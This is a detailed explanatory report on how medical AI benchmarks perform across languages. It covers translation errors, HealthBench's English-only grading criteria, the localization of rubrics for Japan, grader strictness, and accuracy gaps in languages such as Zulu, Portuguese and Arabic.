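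Unnatural phrasing is less likely to change the right answer, but it may change how well a model does. Five models answered the open-ended questions in *HealMed*, and GPT-5.5 graded the answers on a five-point scale. Scores were lower on the reviewed version than on the machine translation in 18 of the 24 combinations of language and question set. The average difference was small, at 0.06 to 0.12 points depending on the language. The team suggests that the grader may favour the literal wording of machine translations. Another possibility is that the models do better when a question's phrasing stays close to English. In either case, a machine-translated test would slightly overstate how well a model answers people who write naturally.

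*HealMed* doesn't break down its corrections by type, so it doesn't show which of these errors is most common. Someone could count them using the reviewers' ratings and comments, which the team has published.

### Problems that remain after a perfect translation

Even a flawless translation keeps the original answer key, which may be wrong under local guidelines, as with the blood pressure of 134/84. It can also keep unfamiliar units, such as a blood sugar of 126 mg/dL where doctors in many other countries would expect 7.0 mmol/L. Leaving the number unchanged is faithful to the source and avoids conversion errors, but it also tests whether the model can handle American units in a language whose speakers may rarely use them.

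Translating a benchmark also copies its wrong or outdated answer keys into each new language. GlobMed includes 4,081 questions from MedMCQA, and each faulty key among them now appears in 20 languages. Because the error affects English as well, it may not show up in the score gap between English and other languages.

A translated benchmark also covers only the subjects in the original, so topics such as Chinese health law and traditional medicine are still missing. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that regional disease patterns and social and cultural conditions matter as much as language.

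Translated text also cannot show how people in another country write about illness. *MedErrBench* (2026), which tests whether models can find and correct mistakes in medical text, tried translating its Chinese cases into Arabic and found that the translations lacked expressions and error patterns specific to Arabic. Half of the open-ended questions in *HealMed* come from people who wrote to the US National Library of Medicine. For those questions, the Zulu version tests whether a model can answer an American's question in Zulu, but a patient in Durban may describe the same symptoms differently or ask about treatments that the American questions don't mention.

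## Grading open-ended answers with criteria written in English

A translated open-ended question keeps a whole list of grading criteria, rather than the single foreign answer key of a multiple-choice question, and any of those criteria may assume one country's drugs, laws or emergency numbers. A further problem with HealthBench, a widely used medical benchmark of this type, is that all of its criteria are in English, although about a fifth of its conversations are in other languages.

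### How HealthBench turns a reply into a score

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025, consists of 5,000 simulated conversations between a model and a patient or clinician. Some have a single message, like every question in *HealMed*, and others have several exchanges. The model under test replies to the user's last message. OpenAI worked with 262 physicians from 60 countries, who wrote a rubric for each conversation. The rubrics contain 48,562 criteria in total, or about ten per conversation (HLTH, 2025).

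A criterion that describes something desirable adds up to 10 points, and one that describes a fault subtracts up to 10. A model grader, originally GPT-4.1, reads the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and decides whether the reply meets it. It does this separately for every criterion. The score for the conversation is then:

score = (points for all the criteria met, including negative ones) ÷ (all the positive points available)

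*HealthBench*, Inspect Evals' guide to a version of the test that anyone can run, gives the example of a woman with type 2 diabetes. Her doctor wants to start her on insulin, but she is afraid of needles and low blood sugar. The table applies the guide's criteria to two invented replies.

| Criterion | Points | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explains why patients need insulin | +5 | met | met |
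| Explains how to monitor safety | +7 | met | met |
| Addresses the fear of needles | +6 | not met | met |
| Advises consulting a professional about the dose | +4 | met | met |
| Makes up clinical information | −8 | not met | met |
| Is too complex and technical | −2 | met | not met |
| **Score** | | **14/22 = 64%** | **14/22 = 64%** |

Replies A and B get the same score. Reply A is too technical and ignores the woman's fear. Reply B covers everything but contains a made-up fact, which could be much more dangerous.

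A reply can score below zero if its penalties exceed its positive points. The overall score is the average over all conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

Thorough replies do well on this scale because 39% of the criteria concern completeness and 33% concern accuracy. Physicians who wrote replies without help from AI averaged 0.13, while OpenAI's April 2025 models averaged 0.49. As with the Chinese benchmark ClinConsensus, the physicians probably scored lower partly because doctors leave out what they consider obvious.

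### Replies in Spanish, criteria in English

Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, used the 3,931 English conversations in HealthBench. The other 1,069, or 21%, are therefore in other languages. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* that the scenarios cover 49 languages, but according to HLTH, 49 is the number of languages the physicians are proficient in.

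Even so, HealthBench is unusually multilingual for a test of this kind. In *The Validity Gap in Health AI Evaluation*, Rajkomar, Sudarshan and colleagues (2026) took HealthBench and five other sets of health questions, removed the questions from professionals, and had GPT-5.2 classify the remaining 18,707. It labelled 96.4% as English.

A hospital in Milan that tests a model on HealthBench's Italian conversations will have a grader compare Italian replies with English criteria. The grader may miss matches that it would catch if both were in the same language. Liu and colleagues found signs of this while choosing conversations for a study of model graders. English replies to Spanish messages often scored higher than Spanish replies, and translating the rubrics into Spanish raised the average grade of the Spanish replies. The team then dropped all non-English conversations from its evaluation.

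English replies could score higher because the models give better medical advice in English. The result with translated rubrics is stronger evidence of a grading problem, because translating a rubric doesn't improve a reply. It isn't conclusive, though, since a translated criterion may be vaguer and therefore easier to meet. Grading the English replies against the Spanish rubrics as well would help settle the question. If the English replies' grades fell while the Spanish replies' grades rose, the likely cause would be whether the reply and the rubric were in the same language. If both rose, the translated criteria would probably be more lenient.

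Liu and colleagues call these checks exploratory and give no figures, so the size of the effect is unknown. But it is worrying that English replies did so well, because someone who writes to a chatbot in Spanish may not be able to read them.

### The 2025 test in Japanese

In *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to translate all 5,000 conversations into Japanese. GPT-4.1 then replied in Japanese, and a GPT-4.1 grader compared the replies with the original English criteria. The overall score was 0.446, down from the 0.479 OpenAI had reported for the same model.

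OpenAI's score of 0.479 comes from the original conversations, a fifth of which are in languages other than English. OpenAI also ran the test several times, while the Japanese team could afford only one run. The drop of 0.033 is therefore a rough estimate of the combined effect of translation, weaker performance in Japanese and unsuitable criteria.

| Type of criterion | OpenAI's result | Japanese | Change |
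|---|---|---|---|
| Following instructions | 0.631 | 0.395 | −0.236 |
| Communication quality | 0.762 | 0.637 | −0.125 |
| Accuracy | 0.604 | 0.536 | −0.068 |
| Completeness | 0.393 | 0.329 | −0.064 |
| Awareness of context | 0.381 | 0.343 | −0.038 |
| **Overall** | **0.479** | **0.446** | **−0.033** |

Hisada and colleagues conclude that GPT-4.1 kept most of its medical knowledge in Japanese but didn't phrase its replies as the English criteria required. The scores by criterion type only weakly support this. Every criterion belongs to one of the five types, yet the score for each type fell by more than the overall score. The team may have calculated the scores by type differently from OpenAI, in which case the changes in the table are unreliable.

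In a more informative example, a person newly diagnosed with type 2 diabetes asks what to eat, and GPT-4.1 recommends lean meat, fish, tofu and natto (fermented soybeans) as sources of protein. This is sensible advice in Japan, but one criterion called for examples such as tempeh, cottage cheese and Greek yogurt, and the grader marked it as not met. The criterion also called for advice to eat more protein to feel full, and the grader objected that the reply didn't include this, so replacing the list of foods might not have changed the verdict.

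A Japanese model, LLM-jp-3.1, scored −0.062 overall. When a user with sickle cell anemia, an inherited blood disease, couldn't see a doctor and asked about painkillers, the model named two common ones but gave no doses and didn't list danger signs such as chest pain or fever. Those omissions would matter in any country, so unsuitable criteria can't fully explain its low score.

To find out how much of HealthBench suits Japan, the team had another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classify the conversations and the rubrics separately.

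| Classification | Conversations | Rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Directly applicable in Japan | 4,106 (82.1%) | 1,956 (39.1%) |
| Applicable with adjustments | 716 | 2,855 |
| Not applicable | 133 | 189 |

The table has no classification for 45 of the conversations. One of the rubrics that Gemini considered inapplicable was about short-term use of clobetasol, a strong steroid, without a doctor's supervision. Clobetasol is available only on prescription in Japan.

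Hisada and colleagues write that over 60% of the "criteria" need changes, but the model gave one label per conversation and the figures in the table add up to 5,000, so the 60% is a share of whole rubrics. A rubric with nine suitable criteria and one American telephone number could count as needing adjustment. If each of the 3,044 rubrics in the lower two rows had only one unsuitable criterion, 6% of all 48,562 criteria would be unsuitable. The true share is probably higher, but the study can't show how much higher.

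No Japanese doctor checked the classifications. In later work, two physicians independently judged how much change 80 HealthBench rubrics needed for Japan (none, minor or major) and agreed on only 43, which suggests that such labels vary a good deal even between experts.

### Unsuitable criteria for a chatbot in Mumbai

Grading criteria can be wrong for a country even without translation. In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot a Mumbai charity developed to inform women about sexual and reproductive health. They gave it 330 single-message HealthBench questions on the subject and graded the 244 answers it gave in English. The scores were consistently low, although local healthcare providers had rated several of the answers highly.

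One user asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public. The chatbot answered that India has no law against it and suggested a shawl for privacy. The grader marked the answer down because it didn't mention American legal protections or differences between countries. When asked the cost of a contraceptive coil, the chatbot said that government hospitals fit them for free and gave a pharmacy price in rupees, but the criterion called for American insurance coverage and a price range in dollars.

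The user in the first case hadn't said where she lived, so it was reasonable to expect a general chatbot to mention that laws vary. Requiring American law is harder to defend. Some other low marks may have been deserved. A woman who was depressed and crying every day two weeks after giving birth asked for medicines, possibly herbal ones. The chatbot suggested herbal tea, warm milk, meditation and seeing a doctor, but the criterion required examples of antidepressants. Dey and colleagues object that a chatbot shouldn't suggest prescription drugs without a consultation, but they don't show that the advice it gave was adequate.

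Two of the study's seven authors work for the charity, and the people who reviewed the answers were also authors, so the review wasn't independent. The study also doesn't report an average score or the number of unfair verdicts. Its examples still show that a good answer in English can lose points because it is about India, and translating the rubric into Hindi wouldn't help.

### Rewriting 79 cases for Japan

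Three researchers from the 2025 study later worked with physicians to produce a version of HealthBench for Japan. *JHealthBench-L* (Hisada, Orimo and colleagues, 2026) localizes 79 conversations with patients and other non-professionals, and 1,022 criteria.

GPT-5.5 first translated the conversations and rubrics into Japanese without adapting them, and the team kept this translation for comparison. The team then selected 300 candidate cases across 15 specialties, deliberately including many that seemed to need major changes. For each, GPT-5.5 searched the web and drafted a localized version, citing Japanese government agencies, medical societies and drug package inserts. It was instructed not to add or delete criteria or change their points.

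Five specialists went through 80 of the cases. For each criterion, they could choose the model's draft or the plain translation, write their own version, or delete the criterion. They chose the draft for 80.7% of the criteria and the translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4%. Two other physicians then reviewed each case without knowing the source of each criterion's text. Both approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes. They were about three times as likely to find problems in plain translations (14.1%) as in the drafts (5.0%). The authors, including physicians, settled the remaining disputes and dropped one case because the user wanted a translation from English into French. The team budgeted about 80 hours of physicians' time for the whole process and paid about 860,000 yen, or 11,000 yen per case.

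Many of the changes were straightforward, such as replacing American blood pressure stages with those of the Japanese guideline. Others required more thought. One example was a trial case about cough syrup, originally in Italian, that the team used to brief the physicians. Replacing the Italian product's name with that of a Japanese one would not have been enough, because the two have different ingredients. A penalty for naming the wrong ingredient might then have applied to a correct statement about the Japanese syrup, so the team had to rewrite the criterion to penalize the same kind of mistake.

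Some errors in the model's drafts were easy to overlook. The reviewers caught five foreign assumptions, one of which was that a named Japanese institution offered a service that doesn't exist in Japan.

Roughly a third of the 67 criteria that the physicians flagged were already faulty in HealthBench itself. In a conversation about postpartum depression, a reply could earn 7 points for suggesting that the patient split or skip a dose of her antidepressant, and lose 10 for recommending the same thing without advising her to consult her psychiatrist. Another criterion subtracted 8 points for telling someone with an emergency to follow the dispatcher's instructions, and the physicians changed it to add 8 instead. The plain translation still contains these faults.

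### Similar rankings, different verdicts

The team tested 18 models on the plain translation and the localized version, with three replies per conversation. The average score rose from 0.424 to 0.451. The models' ranking stayed similar, with a Kendall's tau of 0.817.

Kendall's tau measures how far two rankings agree. It compares every possible pair of models and is calculated as:

tau = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

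Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and completely reversed ones have a tau of −1. Eighteen models make 153 pairs, so a tau of 0.817 means that 139 pairs kept their order and 14 switched: (139 − 14) ÷ 153 = 0.817.

The individual verdicts changed much more. In 44 cases, the conversation was the same in both versions, so the team could grade the same replies against both sets of criteria. A model grader doesn't always give the same verdict twice, and this one reversed 7.3% of its verdicts even on criteria with identical wording. It reversed 17.7% on criteria with modified wording, so the modifications probably account for about ten percentage points of that. On criteria that GPT-5.5 had substantially adapted to Japanese conditions, it reversed 25.5%.

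A chest pain case, originally in Brazilian Portuguese, shows how this can happen. In the plain translation, one criterion awarded 9 points for telling the user to call one of Brazil's emergency numbers, and none of the 54 replies from the 18 models did so. The localized version changed the number to Japan's 119, and 48 of the same replies earned the points. The other six recommended an ambulance or an emergency department without giving the number. One Claude Opus 5.5 reply's score for the whole case rose from 0.51 to 0.84, although only four of the 25 verdicts changed. Nearly every model gained the same 9 points, so the emergency-number criterion hardly affected their ranking.

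Changes in opposite directions can also cancel out within a case. On the 44 cases with identical conversations, the localized criteria raised the average score by only 0.018, which could be due to chance.

Some of the differences between models did change in ways that would matter to a hospital choosing one:

| Model | Plain translation | Localized version |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.556 | 0.627 |
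| GPT-6.1-Sol | 0.497 | 0.574 |
| Weblab-MedLLM | 0.517 | 0.510 |
| Qwen3-Swallow-8B-SFT | 0.386 | 0.425 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.338 | 0.317 |

Weblab-MedLLM, which has extra training on Japanese medical texts, scored higher than GPT-6.1-Sol on the plain translation but clearly lower on the localized version. Swallow, a version of Qwen3-8B with further training on Japanese, led the original model by 0.048 on the plain translation and by 0.108 on the localized version. A hospital that used only the plain translation would have underestimated the benefit of Swallow's Japanese training.

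Adapting the criteria to Japan doesn't account for all of these changes. The localized version also includes the corrections to HealthBench's own faults, and 35 of the conversations differ between the two versions. The sample also has an unusually large number of cases that needed changes, so the 17.7% can't be applied to HealthBench as a whole.

### What physicians can check about a grader

One response to these problems is to have physicians check the model grader, as Hisada and colleagues did in Japanese. While reviewing the rubrics, two physicians per case also graded one model's reply, and the team settled their disagreements to produce 997 verdicts. The chosen grader, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 0.851 against these verdicts on balanced F1, a measure of agreement that gives equal weight to "met" and "not met" and has a maximum of 1. The physicians scored only 0.756 against each other.

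The grader wasn't necessarily better than a physician, however. Its score compares it with the settled verdicts, while the physicians' score compares two people with each other before they had resolved their differences. Measured against the settled verdicts, the physicians scored 0.858 and 0.898, slightly higher than the grader, though this comparison somewhat favours them because their own judgments had helped to produce those verdicts. On 52 of the original HealthBench cases, for which separate physicians' verdicts were available, graders working in English scored about 0.67 and the physicians scored 0.73 against each other. The grader therefore seems roughly comparable to a physician, which is good enough for many purposes.

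Graders can agree on individual verdicts and still differ greatly in strictness. All nine grader set-ups the team tried gave lower scores than the physicians' settled verdicts implied, by an average of 0.046 for Qwen3.8-27B and 0.219 for GPT-6.1-Sol. Switching from Qwen3.8-27B to GPT-6.1-Sol would lower the average score by about 0.17, five times the drop that the 2025 study found in Japanese. Liu and colleagues saw similar differences when they used graders to train models. In one case, the rubric required a reply to say that no one should override a child's refusal to donate bone marrow, and the reply said the opposite. GPT-4o-mini rated the reply 4.99 out of 5, while a DeepSeek model gave it 1.96.

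A comparison between languages is therefore unreliable if the grader changes along with the language. Yang and colleagues, who built the GlobMed dataset, extended 30 HealthBench cases to six languages. GPT-5.5 graded the English replies, and two medical experts graded each of the others. DeepSeek-R1 scored 0.511 in English, 0.608 in Yoruba and 0.719 in Japanese. Gemini 2.5 Flash also scored lower in English than in every other language. Yang and colleagues take the results as evidence that performance varies between languages. A stricter grader in English is a better explanation, because it is very unlikely that both models give worse medical advice in English than in Yoruba.

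Using the same grader for every language removes this problem, but the grader could still be stricter in some languages than in others. Physicians would have to check its grades in each language, with the criteria in the language that the actual test uses. The Japanese physicians checked a grader that read both replies and criteria in Japanese, so their results don't show how well it would judge Japanese replies against English criteria. *HealMed*'s grader gave slightly lower grades after experts had corrected the translated questions, which is another reason for such checks.

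Even a perfect grader can't correct an unsuitable rubric. If a criterion requires a Brazilian emergency number, a physician and a model would agree that a reply recommending Japan's 119 fails it, but that verdict would be useless in Japan. *GAPS* (2025) makes the broader criticism that HealthBench's physicians wrote and weighted the criteria without formally linking them to guidelines or evidence. Such links would show a reviewer in another country which guideline to replace, but they wouldn't help with mistakes that no one anticipated. If a reply invents a drug interaction and the rubric has no criterion for made-up information, the grader can judge every criterion correctly and the mistake still won't lower the model's score.

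## How much accuracy changes with language

How much accuracy a language model loses outside English depends on the language and the model. For *HealMed*, 14 models answered the same 600 exam questions and statement pairs in nine languages. On average they scored 2.1 percentage points lower in Spanish than in English and 28.9 points lower in Zulu, though the best models lost much less.

### Losses in eight languages

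The table gives the average number of points lost compared with English, with equal weight for each of the six question sets.

| Language | All 14 models | Five proprietary models | Nine open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 2.1 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Portuguese | 3.0 | 1.8 | 3.7 |
| German | 3.8 | 1.6 | 5.0 |
| Thai | 5.9 | 2.9 | 7.6 |
| Japanese | 6.1 | 3.3 | 7.6 |
| Chinese | 6.5 | 3.7 | 8.0 |
| Swahili | 15.4 | 3.7 | 21.9 |
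| Zulu | 28.9 | 9.4 | 39.7 |

Proprietary models run only on services that their developers control. The five here are OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and o4-mini, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5. Anyone can download the open models, three of which have extra medical training. Qwen3-32B counts as two of the nine because the team ran it both with and without written-out reasoning.

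*HealMed* classes Thai, like Swahili and Zulu, as a lower-resource language, yet models lost about as much accuracy in Thai as in Japanese or Chinese. One small medical model, MediPhi, raises the average loss in all three languages because it lost 22 to 25 points in each. Without it, the average loss would be 4.4 points in Thai and 5.3 in Chinese.

The team also compared each model's average in the six higher-resource languages, including English, with its average in the three lower-resource ones. The difference was 1.9 to 5.5 points for the proprietary models and 13.6 to 20.8 points for the medical models. Two general open models, Qwen2.5-72B and Gemma 3 27B, had almost the same overall accuracy (65.0% and 65.3%), but their differences were 26.8 and 9.7 points.

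The proprietary models' average drops in accuracy are small partly because they combine Zulu with Thai and Swahili. In Zulu alone, these models lost between 5.7 points (GPT-5.4) and 13.2 points (Claude Sonnet 5). Sonnet's share of wrong answers nearly doubled, from 14% in English to 27% in Zulu.

Age can't be the main reason for the difference between the proprietary and open models, although most of the proprietary ones are newer than the open ones, which date from September 2024 to May 2025. Qwen3-32B came out in the same month as OpenAI's o4-mini, but it lost about 50 points in Zulu, while o4-mini lost 9.9.

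Medical training had no consistent effect. MedGemma 27B, a medical version of Gemma 3 27B, scored 6 points higher than Gemma in English but 9 points lower in Zulu. HuatuoGPT-o1, a medical version of Qwen2.5-72B, improved on the original by 4 points in English and 18 in Zulu.

### Zulu scores below chance

Without written-out reasoning, Qwen3-32B scored 8.0%, 4.0%, 1.3% and 5.3% on the four sets of exam questions in Zulu. Random guessing would have scored higher, so the model must often have failed to return a usable answer letter. The instructions were in the same language as the question and told the model to give only one letter. The test cut off each answer after 32 tokens (pieces of text, often shorter than a word). A model that misinterpreted the Zulu instruction could therefore be marked wrong even if it had the medical knowledge to answer correctly.

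Raising every below-chance score to chance would reduce the average Zulu loss by only about one point. But a model can miss some letters and still score above chance, and a comparison with GlobMed suggests this may have happened. Yang and colleagues tested many of the same models on the full HEAD-QA test set, from which the *HealMed* team drew 75 questions.

| Model | HEAD-QA in Zulu, GlobMed | HEAD-QA in Zulu, *HealMed* |
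|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 82.5% | 85.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 64.7% | 54.7% |
| MedGemma 27B | 65.9% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 44.0% | 9.3% |

A score from a sample of 75 questions can easily be 10 points off by chance, but not 26 or 35. Reviewers changed only about 1% of the Zulu words, so their corrections are unlikely to explain differences that large. The two projects probably differed in how they prompted the models or read their answers. Their results for o4-mini agree well, which suggests that the strongest models' small drops in accuracy in Zulu are more trustworthy than the very large drops of some weaker models.

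Small differences on a single question set mean little. GPT-5.4 got 92.0% on the MedQA questions in English and 97.3% in both Thai and Swahili, a difference of four questions. The loss of accuracy in Thai is also uncertain because of translation quality, as an earlier section described.

### Answers in the model's own words

Ten of the models also answered 400 open-ended questions in each language. GPT-5.5 graded every answer from 1 to 5 on five qualities, such as completeness and agreement with medical consensus. The average grade was lower than in English by 0.09 to 0.27 points in the other higher-resource languages, 0.36 in Thai, 0.94 in Swahili and 1.26 in Zulu. In English, 10.3% of answers had a grade below 3, compared with 59.7% in Zulu.

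Language problems made many of the Zulu answers hard to use. The grader found problems with medical terms in 64.2% of the answers and serious fluency problems in 52.7%. In 30.9%, the model answered in the wrong language or mixed languages confusingly. A multiple-choice test would miss these problems because the model writes only a letter. Refusals were too rare to affect the results.

| Model | English | Swahili | Zulu |
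|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 4.31 | 3.52 | 3.33 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 4.14 | 2.12 | 1.92 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.10 | 4.30 | 4.23 |
| MedGemma 27B | 3.90 | 3.47 | 2.95 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.74 | 3.83 | 3.98 |

English scores would have been a poor guide for choosing a model for Zulu speakers. Of the ten models, Gemini 3 Flash ranked last in English but second in Zulu, while Qwen2.5-72B ranked third in English but ninth in Zulu.

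GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash probably scored higher in Zulu than in English because the grader was less strict in some languages, not because their medical answers were better. Medical experts checked 45 of its grades in each of three languages. Its grades were 0.76 points lower than the experts' in Japanese, 0.44 lower in Chinese and almost the same in Thai. These differences are larger than the average loss in any of the higher-resource languages, so those losses could come entirely from the grading. The average losses in Swahili and Zulu are larger, but no expert checked the grader in either language, or in English.

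### GlobMed-Bench: 56 models in 12 languages

Yang and colleagues used their GlobMed translations for a much larger test, GlobMed-Bench. It has 9,670 questions from the same six sources as *HealMed*'s exam questions and statement pairs, and each model answered every question five times in each language. Chance therefore affects its results much less. The 12 languages include French, Korean, Yoruba and Wolof, which *HealMed* lacks, but not Thai.

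Gemini 2.5 Flash and o4-mini had the best overall scores, at 77.25% and 77.22%. The best open model, gpt-oss-120B, scored 74.74%, so the gap between proprietary and open models was smaller than in *HealMed*. The table shows five models' accuracy on HEAD-QA.

| Model | English | Spanish | Chinese | Korean | Swahili | Zulu | Yoruba | Wolof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 90.3% | 90.5% | 88.9% | 87.1% | 86.7% | 82.5% | 76.1% | 47.2% |
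| DeepSeek-R1 | 89.6% | 89.9% | 88.3% | 86.7% | 84.1% | 77.4% | 69.8% | 65.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 89.7% | 89.0% | 87.6% | 84.1% | 77.1% | 64.7% | 58.5% | 51.1% |
| MedGemma 27B | 86.1% | 86.0% | 82.2% | 80.7% | 77.8% | 65.9% | 50.9% | 18.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.3% | 62.2% | 56.8% | 42.5% | 37.1% | 14.4% | 19.8% | 23.7% |

DeepSeek-R1 is a version of DeepSeek-V3 that reasons at length before it answers. The two models were level in English, but R1 was 7 points ahead in Swahili and 11 to 15 points ahead in Zulu, Yoruba and Wolof. Reasoning may let a model work out an unclear sentence or switch to a language it knows better. *HealMed* found such switching in HuatuoGPT-o1, which reasoned mainly in English in all seven Thai answers that showed its reasoning.

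Switching on reasoning raised Qwen3-14B's accuracy from 46.9% to 64.4% in Swahili but left it at about 27% in Zulu. Presumably a model has to understand enough of the question before it can reason about it.

Translation errors can't account for most of o4-mini's 43-point drop in Wolof. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 78% of the Wolof questions correctly, so most of the translations must be good enough to answer. Poor translation could still explain some of the drop, since Yang and colleagues report no expert ratings for Wolof.

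### Questions that began in Spanish

Four of the six question sets were originally in English. On these, most of the 56 models did significantly worse in most other languages than in English, even in higher-resource languages such as French and German. The other two sets, HEAD-QA and MedExpQA, come from Spanish exams. When Yang and colleagues compared results on these sets with those in Spanish, the differences among higher-resource languages were much smaller. Lower-resource languages were far behind in both comparisons.

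The strongest models had no clear lead in English on the Spanish exams. GPT-5, for example, scored 90.4% on HEAD-QA in English and 90.9% in Spanish. This suggests that part of the usual English advantage comes from using the questions' original text, not from models being better at medicine in English. The original has no translation errors, and a model may have seen it in training. A hospital in Madrid or Milan therefore has reason to suspect that some of a 3-point gap on translated American questions would disappear on a local exam.

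Smaller models do better in English. Llama 3.1 8B scored 12 points higher on HEAD-QA in English than in Spanish, even though the English version was translated from the Spanish. The small models tested on the Spanish MedExpQA questions in 2024 also did better in English.

The two groups of questions differ in more than their original language, which weakens the comparison. Both Spanish sets consist of exam questions, while two of the four English sets consist of statement pairs, which may be more sensitive to wording. In French, German, Spanish and Portuguese, DeepSeek-R1 lost 6 to 9 points on the pairs from hospital notes but none on HEAD-QA.

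*HealMed* allows a fairer comparison, though only for exam questions. Averaged over all 14 models and over German, Spanish and Portuguese, scores were about 2 points lower than in English on the two Spanish exams and about 3 points lower on the two English-language sets. This difference of about one point is in the direction expected if a test's original language matters, but with so few questions it could be chance. The original language probably explains some of the gap between English and other European languages, but very little of the gap between English and Zulu.

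### Brazilian case reports in Portuguese and English

Exam questions give the model a list of answers. For *Beyond English benchmarks*, researchers in Brazil and Canada built a test called ClinicalBr from 2,892 reports on real patients, published in 28 Brazilian medical journals. Each case is available in Portuguese and English.

The team divided each report into the patient's history and symptoms, the test results, the diagnosis and the treatment. A program then removed the diagnosis wherever it appeared. Four models had to name the diagnosis, list the conditions a doctor should consider (the differential diagnosis), choose tests and, once given the diagnosis, plan the treatment. One was Sabiá-4, which the Brazilian company Maritaca AI trained on Portuguese text.

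A model grader decided whether each diagnosis matched the one in the report. A program scored the lists of conditions and tests with F1, which rewards correct items and penalizes extra ones. Three model graders marked the treatment plans. The table shows the English score minus the Portuguese score, with all four scales converted to 0 to 100.

| Task | MedGemma 27B | Sabiá-4 | DeepSeek-R1 | o3-mini |
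|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the diagnosis | +12.1 | +10.7 | +7.5 | +8.1 |
| Differential diagnosis | +2.4 | −0.3* | −1.7 | −0.5* |
| Choosing tests | −1.2 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.4* |
| Planning treatment | −2.7 | −1.3 | −2.2 | −1.6 |

\* The 95% confidence interval includes zero.

English had a clear advantage only in naming the diagnosis. MedGemma was right in 52.3% of cases in English and 40.1% in Portuguese. Sabiá-4 also did much better in English, despite its Portuguese training.

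The team concludes that the language gap appears when models recall a single fact but not when they reason about a case. MedGemma and Sabiá-4, which the team regards as more dependent on recall, had larger gaps than the reasoning models DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini. The hypothesis is reasonable, but four models are too few to establish it, and the gap could disappear for other reasons.

The scores for choosing tests are so low, at most 5.3 out of 100, that they leave almost no room for a difference between languages. A report typically mentions six or seven tests, and a model gets no credit for a sensible test that the patient's own doctors didn't order. The paper is also inconsistent about this task. Its table puts Portuguese slightly ahead for all four models, but according to its text, English was ahead for three of them.

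The grading could also explain the gap. The team found that one of the three treatment graders, Qwen2.5-72B, tended to give the Portuguese plans higher marks. With all three graders' marks combined, the plans' accuracy differed by at most half a point between the languages. But the diagnosis task, which produced the main result, had only one grader, gpt-oss-120b. If it was more likely to recognize a match in English, for example when a model used a synonym for the disease, the true gap is smaller than the reported 7.5 to 12.1 points. Brazilian doctors could check this by grading a few hundred of the diagnoses in both languages.

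The reports may also have been in the models' training data, since they are free to read online. Accuracy was similar for every publication year from 2015 to 2024, but this is weak evidence against memorization because most of those reports were already online when the models were trained. Some of the journals publish in English, and a model that had memorized their reports would do better on the English versions of those cases.

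All four models diagnosed the 219 cases involving tropical diseases at least as accurately as the full set, in both languages, although the team had expected these cases to be harder. In Portuguese, Sabiá-4 was correct on 51.3% of them, compared with 43.4% of the full set. The team suggests that diseases such as dengue and Chagas disease are well covered in the medical literature. The most common disease in the group, with 71 cases, was tuberculosis, which doctors see all over the world. The result is therefore encouraging for Brazilian hospitals, but it is limited evidence of how well the models diagnose rare local diseases.

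### An Arabic exam and its English translation

Abouzahir, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Empirical Evaluation of Large Language Models for Arabic Medical Tasks*, also started from questions in the local language. They used Google Translate to translate MedAraBench, a set of medical exam questions in Modern Standard Arabic (the formal written language), into English. They tested six open models on both versions.

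| Model | Arabic | English | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 62.4% | 62.9% | 0.5 |
| MedGemma 27B | 49.2% | 52.3% | 3.1 |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 50.3% | 57.8% | 7.5 |
| Meditron 3 70B | 50.5% | 58.8% | 8.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 42.1% | 57.6% | 15.5 |
| Med42 70B | 33.6% | 53.2% | 19.6 |

Errors in the English translation would lower the English scores, so the true gaps may be larger than these. The instructions probably also made the measured gaps smaller. They were in English even for the Arabic questions, because the models had responded better to English instructions in early trials. A patient or doctor who writes everything in Arabic wouldn't have that help.

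The models also ran under different conditions. The team compressed the three 70B models to about a quarter of their normal size to fit them on its computers. MedGemma and Mistral Small ran uncompressed, and the team used DeepSeek through its developer's service. The three compressed models had the largest gaps. If compression damages a model's Arabic more than its English, it accounts for some of the difference, and a hospital whose computers can run the models uncompressed would see smaller gaps. Testing one of the models with and without compression would show whether it does.

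Abouzahir and colleagues examined whether the way models split text into tokens could explain the accuracy gap between Arabic and English. Arabic words averaged about 2.4 tokens and English words 1.5 or 1.6. But this can't be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek split Arabic words about as finely as Llama and Med42 did and had almost no gap. Accuracy also fell on longer questions in Arabic but stayed fairly steady in English, and harder questions from the later years of medical school lowered accuracy more in Arabic than in English.

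In another test, DeepSeek and Med42 had to write out the answer instead of giving its letter, and a program measured how closely the text matched the correct option. DeepSeek's gap grew from 0.5 to 6.2 points. Abouzahir and colleagues take this as a sign that writing exposes difficulties that multiple choice hides, which fits the *HealMed* results in Zulu. However, they limited answers to 15 tokens in both languages, enough for nine or ten English words but only about six Arabic ones, so some Arabic answers may have been cut short. Med42's gap shrank from 19.6 to 10.9 points, so the two models don't show a common pattern.

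DeepSeek's equal scores in Arabic and English are good evidence that an open model can avoid a large accuracy gap in a language with a different script. But DeepSeek got more than a third of the questions wrong in both languages, either because the questions are hard or because some of the answer keys are faulty, so its scores don't show that it is good enough to use.

### Whether the gap is closing

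The accuracy gap between English and other widely used languages has arguably nearly closed. The proprietary models tested in *HealMed* lost less than 4 points on average in every language except Zulu. DeepSeek did equally well in Arabic and English, and the 2025 comparison of yes/no health questions in Chinese and English found no significant difference.

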